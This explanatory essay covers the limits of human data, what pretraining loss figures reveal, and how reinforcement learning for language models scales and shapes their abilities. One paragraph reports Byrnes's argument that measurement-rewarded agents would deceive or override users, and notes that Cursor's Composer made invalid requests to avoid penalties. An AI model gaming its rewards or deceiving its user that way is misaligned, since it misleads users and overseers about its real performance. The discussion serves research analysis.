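In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. They write that developers have used or will soon use most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model, and that no dataset contains discoveries that nobody has made yet. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years.

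Silver and Sutton also want to replace human judgments as rewards. A person who rates a plan before anyone has tried it can reward only ideas they already recognize as good. Silver and Sutton would instead use measured results, such as a heart rate, an exam score or a carbon dioxide level, and let the user's feedback determine which measurements matter.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, as its main example. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and produced about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This supports the paper's prediction that data from systems' own experience will far exceed human data, but AlphaProof still relied heavily on human data at the start.

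After interviewing Sutton, who had dismissed language models as a dead end, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but may still have been a necessary step. He noted that the original AlphaGo began by imitating human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaGo Zero later surpassed it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't learn from scratch either. Evolution gives a newborn zebra a brain that lets it run within minutes, and Karpathy sees pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

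In a 2025 post on *The Era of Experience*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an agent rewarded on the proposed measurements would learn to pursue the measurements themselves, and would deceive or override its user if that worked better. Cursor's Composer showed a mild version of this behavior when it made invalid requests to avoid penalties.

Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Proof checkers provide nearly the same conditions, which is why AlphaProof could go so far beyond its human examples. A business plan has to be tested in the real world, which is slow and can be done only once, so the case for learning from experience is much weaker there, even if human data limits how good a model can get.

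### What lower loss buys

Silver and Sutton could be right about the ceiling even if models are still far from it. In that case, pretraining would keep improving and making models more useful. The best public evidence on this appeared in late 2026, when two leading companies published their pretraining losses.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction, as a shared measure of progress and agree on limits based partly on it. They would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also released OpenAI's perplexity results since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code the models had not seen. In *Pre-training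 is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took these results as confirmation that pretraining was still improving, and was struck by how well perplexity continued to track performance in use.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had led an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws. In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve too. He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on the RL stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these figures for OpenAI's models, with a general index of capability called AECI:

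| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used RL to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points higher, with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of o3's gain to RL. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller gain. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

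The table also contains evidence for Pachocki's side. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. The two models differ in other ways, but this is roughly what one would expect if lower loss still improves ability and RL improves it further.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress came from better prediction and how much came from other changes, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's perplexity on text newer than its training data, then modeled the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a function of that perplexity and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year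 for the best open models as a group. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) therefore didn't require better prediction.

If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, particularly once a cap had pushed companies to look for improvements elsewhere. According to oaoage, Kaplan worries that a cap would shift effort towards RL, which could be more dangerous, and also argues that companies could change their measured loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

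### The fall in loss during 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. With a fixed scaling law and steady growth in model size and data, the yearly gains should shrink. So either OpenAI began to scale up much faster, it found a better training recipe, or the measurement is misleading.

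Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists several doubts about the measurement. The unseen dataset is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer covers a file in 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the whole file equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. Without a correction, such a change could hide real progress in the flat part of the curve.

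Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. But Ivanov found that in open models, perplexity on code, web pages and other text gave nearly the same result.

Another objection accepts the measurements but doubts that they show a lasting acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company was catching up. By METR's fit, the loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026 and by another 0.12 in the next nine months. This averages a little under 0.05 a year over the whole period, about twice the earlier rate, compared with about seven times the earlier rate for the last nine months alone.

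Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to this reading. METR has since compared it with OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll gives a wider range for OpenAI's acceleration, four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

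Broad measures of capability show no matching break in 2026, though they should have sped up too if ability depended on loss alone. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on prediction to different degrees over time. That would fit the earlier record. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from what happened after pretraining.

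## How far learning from feedback scales

In RL, a model can keep making new attempts for a person or program to judge, so it is not limited to a fixed dataset. But each judgment conveys very little information, and a single attempt can take thousands of tokens to write. How far RL can scale therefore depends on how much a model can learn from so little information and how much it must already know.

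### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and a checker reports only whether it passed. On average, the report conveys

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely. When the model succeeds 1% of the time, it is only 0.08 bits, because the report is nearly always the failure one would have predicted.

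Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample* (2025), compares this with supervised training, where the learner sees the right answer and gains $-\log_2 p$ bits. For an answer that is one token long, the two formulas give:

| Chance of success | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

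(The last row flatters RL. A learner that sees the right answer also finds out whether its own guess was right, so on average it can't learn less.)

Longer answers widen the gap, since supervised training provides a signal on every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits from each token late in pretraining, but less than 1 bit from 10,000 tokens in RL on long reasoning. An attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two may use a million tokens, in which case the most a model could learn per unit of computation is around a millionth of what it could learn in pretraining.

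Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman, derives the limit from the policy gradient. The update for an attempt is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ multiplied by the advantage. The model's own sample determines the first factor, so only the advantage depends on the reward. If the advantage can take $B$ values, the update conveys at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the reward, however many parameters it changes.

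An experiment in the same post supports this. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. Llama 3.1 8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, and feedback on these attempts can convey at most 320,000 bits. RL with the smallest version of LoRA, which had about 3 million trainable parameters, worked as well as RL on the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, small versions of LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity.

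By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run conveyed at most 5.3 million bits. About forty novels contain that much information at 1 bit per token, the rate Thinking Machines gives as typical for language-model datasets.

### What the count leaves out

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits. They also don't measure how relevant the information is to the task. Feedback on whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant, but some of the bits a model learns from in pretraining encode details that rarely are, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

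*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL succeeds mainly because the reward concerns only the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting tokens is noise for any one task. If RL were as inefficient as information theory suggests, it should be slow, yet it often produces large gains within a few hundred updates and sometimes within ten.

This is true of the average update, but it overstates how good a single update is. Training on a successful attempt raises the probability of everything in it, including irrelevant words, and the changes to those words cancel only when averaged over many attempts. The post also claims that SFT on a model's own successes works less well than RL. On-policy SFT, which trains on fresh successes at every step, is a counterexample, at least for shortening a model's reasoning.

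A few bits can also improve a model a lot if it already has a good set of options. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million. A pretrained model can already do algebra and write English, so RL only has to teach it which of its many approaches to a problem tends to work.

Feedback can provide more than one bit per attempt. A checker can give partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. On-policy distillation provides a signal on every token, but it needs a teacher that is already good at the task.

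### Why RL needs a pretrained model

Patel illustrates the problem with the text "The sky is". Likelihood training immediately gives an untrained model the next word, "blue". With RL, the model guesses words like "halcyon" and "serendipity", and has nothing to learn from until it hits the right token, which takes about 100,000 guesses on average. A three-token answer would take about $10^{15}$ guesses.

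The required change can also be measured in bits. If a model succeeds with probability $q$, the policy that keeps only its successes, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of exactly $\log_2(1/q)$ from the original model. That is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 6.6 bits at 1%, and 50 bits for the three-token answer. Pretraining makes RL practical by making this divergence small.

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because it played against itself. Two equally weak players each win about half their games, so every result provides close to one bit of information, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. But a mathematics problem doesn't get easier when the solver is weak, so developers of language models start with problems the model can sometimes solve and move to harder ones as it improves. They also use midtraining to show the model the kind of behaviour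 that RL will later reward.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Pretraining loss follows a power law, but a success rate can't rise above 100%, so RL needs a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped one:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the success rate after RL computation $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With a $B$ of 2, roughly what they found for their own recipe, doubling the computation from $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50% to 80%. Two further doublings raise it to 94% and then 98%.

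The study used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). In its longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely.

The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe. For example, numerical errors can cause the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them to compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer to reduce this mismatch raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a recipe that does better in a short trial can have a lower ceiling. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its RL computation.

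These ceilings apply to one model and one set of training problems, and Khatri and colleagues measured success on held-out problems from that same set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tested other subjects in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of computation to the first 200 training steps, both almost perfectly, then continued training to step 350. After step 200, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

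### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

Neither law shows how the gains from RL depend on pretraining, because both studies started from models that were already trained. Running both pretraining and RL at many model sizes would be extremely expensive with ordinary language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead, where small models can play reasonably well and an engine can check every move.

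They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, using up to about 52 billion tokens. Each move took four tokens, and the vocabulary had only 81. They then used SFT on 33,000 chess puzzles. Each demonstration gave possible continuations from a pretrained chess model as "reasoning", then the best line among them. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

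The main analysis covers 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, at four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the share solved on the first attempt followed

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\, \log_{10} \frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C$ the RL computation and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The first term is the result at the reference amount, and the second is the gain from each further tenfold increase.

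Pretraining affects both terms. A lower pretraining loss predicted a better result after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL computation and 0.99 at the largest. By the fitted formula, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the share of puzzles solved at the reference amount from about 14% to 24%. Models with more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL. Only the runs with the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to estimate a ceiling. It ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for better-pretrained versions.

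As the compute budget grew, the share that should go to RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Stopping pretraining early on a small budget left RL with too weak a model, but on a larger budget further pretraining brought diminishing returns and RL became the better use of compute. When Shen and colleagues used their formula to choose the model size as well, RL's best share rose from about 20% to 28%. Performance is fairly flat around the optimum, so missing it by a few percentage points makes little difference.

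The chess law would predict both kinds of progress in OpenAI's record, through lower loss and through RL. It also implies that RL improves a model more when the model starts from a lower loss.

The numbers won't carry over to language because chess has exact rules, each puzzle has one solution, and the models were tiny. The formula's errors also more than doubled when the researchers used it to predict the largest model's results from those of the smaller ones. However, the same pattern appeared when they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and ran RL from 14 points during pretraining.

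### Whether RL creates new abilities

If RL only makes a model choose its best existing methods more often, pretraining sets the limit on what the model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for that limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k with hundreds of attempts at each problem.

Models trained with RL did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem. With many attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Given 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems on one mathematics benchmark than its RL-trained version. In another run, RL raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

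Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so training on a stronger model's answers did extend what the model could do.

RL can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But in 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

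The opposite can happen too. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a very hard problem from 0.01% to 5%. The base model has a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, and the trained model is almost certain to. At 256 attempts, RL appears to have created a new ability, but the base model would almost certainly solve the problem too if given 100,000 attempts. Language models give every possible text some probability, so pass@k can't distinguish a new ability from one that was extremely rare. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns against treating pass@k as a perfect measure of a model's reasoning ability.

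Later experiments had mixed results. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the share of 2024 AIME problems it solved within 1,024 attempts fell. On BoxNet, a planning task the model had rarely solved, the share rose from 34% to 51%.

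Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods used in 16 answers to each question before and after RL. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later answers used binary search, which is usually much faster. However, 16 answers is a small sample, and a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time.

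The effect of RL also changes during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. RL made a fair number of them solvable, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable as training went on, so the gains did not show in the total.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that RL adds little after SFT because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions. When the researchers ran RL directly on a partly pretrained model, its success rate rose both with one attempt per question and with 32. SFT can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their mathematics experiments. But their Qwen models had probably seen many worked solutions in pretraining, and 32 attempts are far fewer than 256.

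Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move in chess puzzles by averaging over 128 sampled lines of reasoning for each puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This is why most of their models improved when given one attempt per puzzle but hardly improved when given 16. The models could already produce the rare moves before RL, since a move with a probability of 5% turns up at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time.

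Making a rare behaviour common can still determine whether a model learns a task at all. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. This is very hard for neural networks to learn from answers alone. Most of the training examples are short, with just the bits and the answer, but a few are longer and include the intermediate steps. Models fail to learn the task from next-token training on this text, but succeed when RL follows it.

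Suppose 10% of the training examples are long answers with the steps written out, and the model is always right when it writes out the steps but right only half the time when it doesn't. Its accuracy is 55%, and more next-token training on the same text keeps the share of long answers at 10%. If the developer instead trains the model on its own correct answers, only the short answers are filtered, and half of them drop out. Each round therefore doubles the odds of a long answer, from 1:9 to 2:9 and then 4:9. After seven rounds, 93% of the answers are long and accuracy is about 97%.

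Repetition also matters for the larger dispute, because a behaviour that RL has made common can become the starting point for one that was previously out of reach, as happened in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Yue and colleagues' results show that the RL runs of early 2025 mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. The results don't establish a permanent limit, and Yue and colleagues suggest longer training and better exploration as ways past it.

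### The growing share of computation

Developers have greatly increased the computation they use for RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run took about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pretraining total. For R1 as a whole, the figure was about 5%. OpenAI increased RL computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. By October 2026, Reflection was using over 1.7 times as many GPU-hours for Beam's RL as for its pretraining.

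GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the arithmetic. Shen and colleagues estimate that RL on a model with $N$ parameters takes about $10N$ operations per token: $2N$ to generate the token, $2N$ to compute its probability under the reference model, and $6N$ to train on it. Pretraining takes $6N$. Generation accounts for a fifth of RL's operations, but the model must generate one token at a time, and the processors spend much of that time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. In pretraining, they process all the tokens of a text together. Beam's RL took 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, so it used less than 1.7 times as many operations, and possibly fewer than pretraining.

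For the same reason, the chess study's 32%, which is a share of operations, is not directly comparable with these figures. A developer who pays by the hour would want somewhat less RL than the study recommends.

### Tasks that are hard to check or repeat

More computation helps most when the reward is exact. If a learned reward model supplies the score, heavy optimization eventually exploits its errors, so a developer can't keep improving the model just by training it longer. Writing, advice and management have no exact reward, so how far RL can improve them depends partly on whether gains from checkable tasks carry over.

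Ord suspects that gains from RL carry over to other tasks less than gains from pretraining do. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, while RL provides little information, all of it about tasks that developers selected. He expects RL to bring great depth on those tasks and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse.

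Patel suggests that the gains might stay narrow because a pass or a fail doesn't distinguish a careful general method from a trick that happens to suit the problem. If the model tries the trick more often, RL reinforces it more often, and the general method becomes even rarer. He sees this in models that do extremely well in programming contests but leave foreseeable bugs in larger projects. His explanation is a conjecture, and longer tasks may favour general methods because tricks fail on them more often.

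Many important tasks are also hard to repeat. GRPO learns by comparing several attempts from the same starting point, 16 per problem in R1-Zero's case. A computer can restore a code repository to its original state and run all 16 attempts at once, but nobody can do that with a company, a patient or a negotiation. Cursor avoided this problem for code suggestions because its users made many similar requests and responded to each suggestion quickly. Month-long projects are rarer and take longer to produce feedback. If a model succeeded at 1% of them, it would need 100 projects on average to get one success.

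Judging intermediate steps would give more feedback per project, but someone would have to know which steps were good before the outcome was clear. Patel notes that R1's developers had trouble making step-by-step rewards work.

People don't seem to learn from long projects in this way. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company, who learned mostly from what happened along the way at the last one and hardly at all from the single bit of whether it succeeded. Thinking Machines suggests that the limit of about one bit per attempt may apply only to policy gradients, and that an agent could take in far more if it also learned to predict what it would observe after each action. Predicting observations is likelihood training, but on data that the agent's own actions produce.
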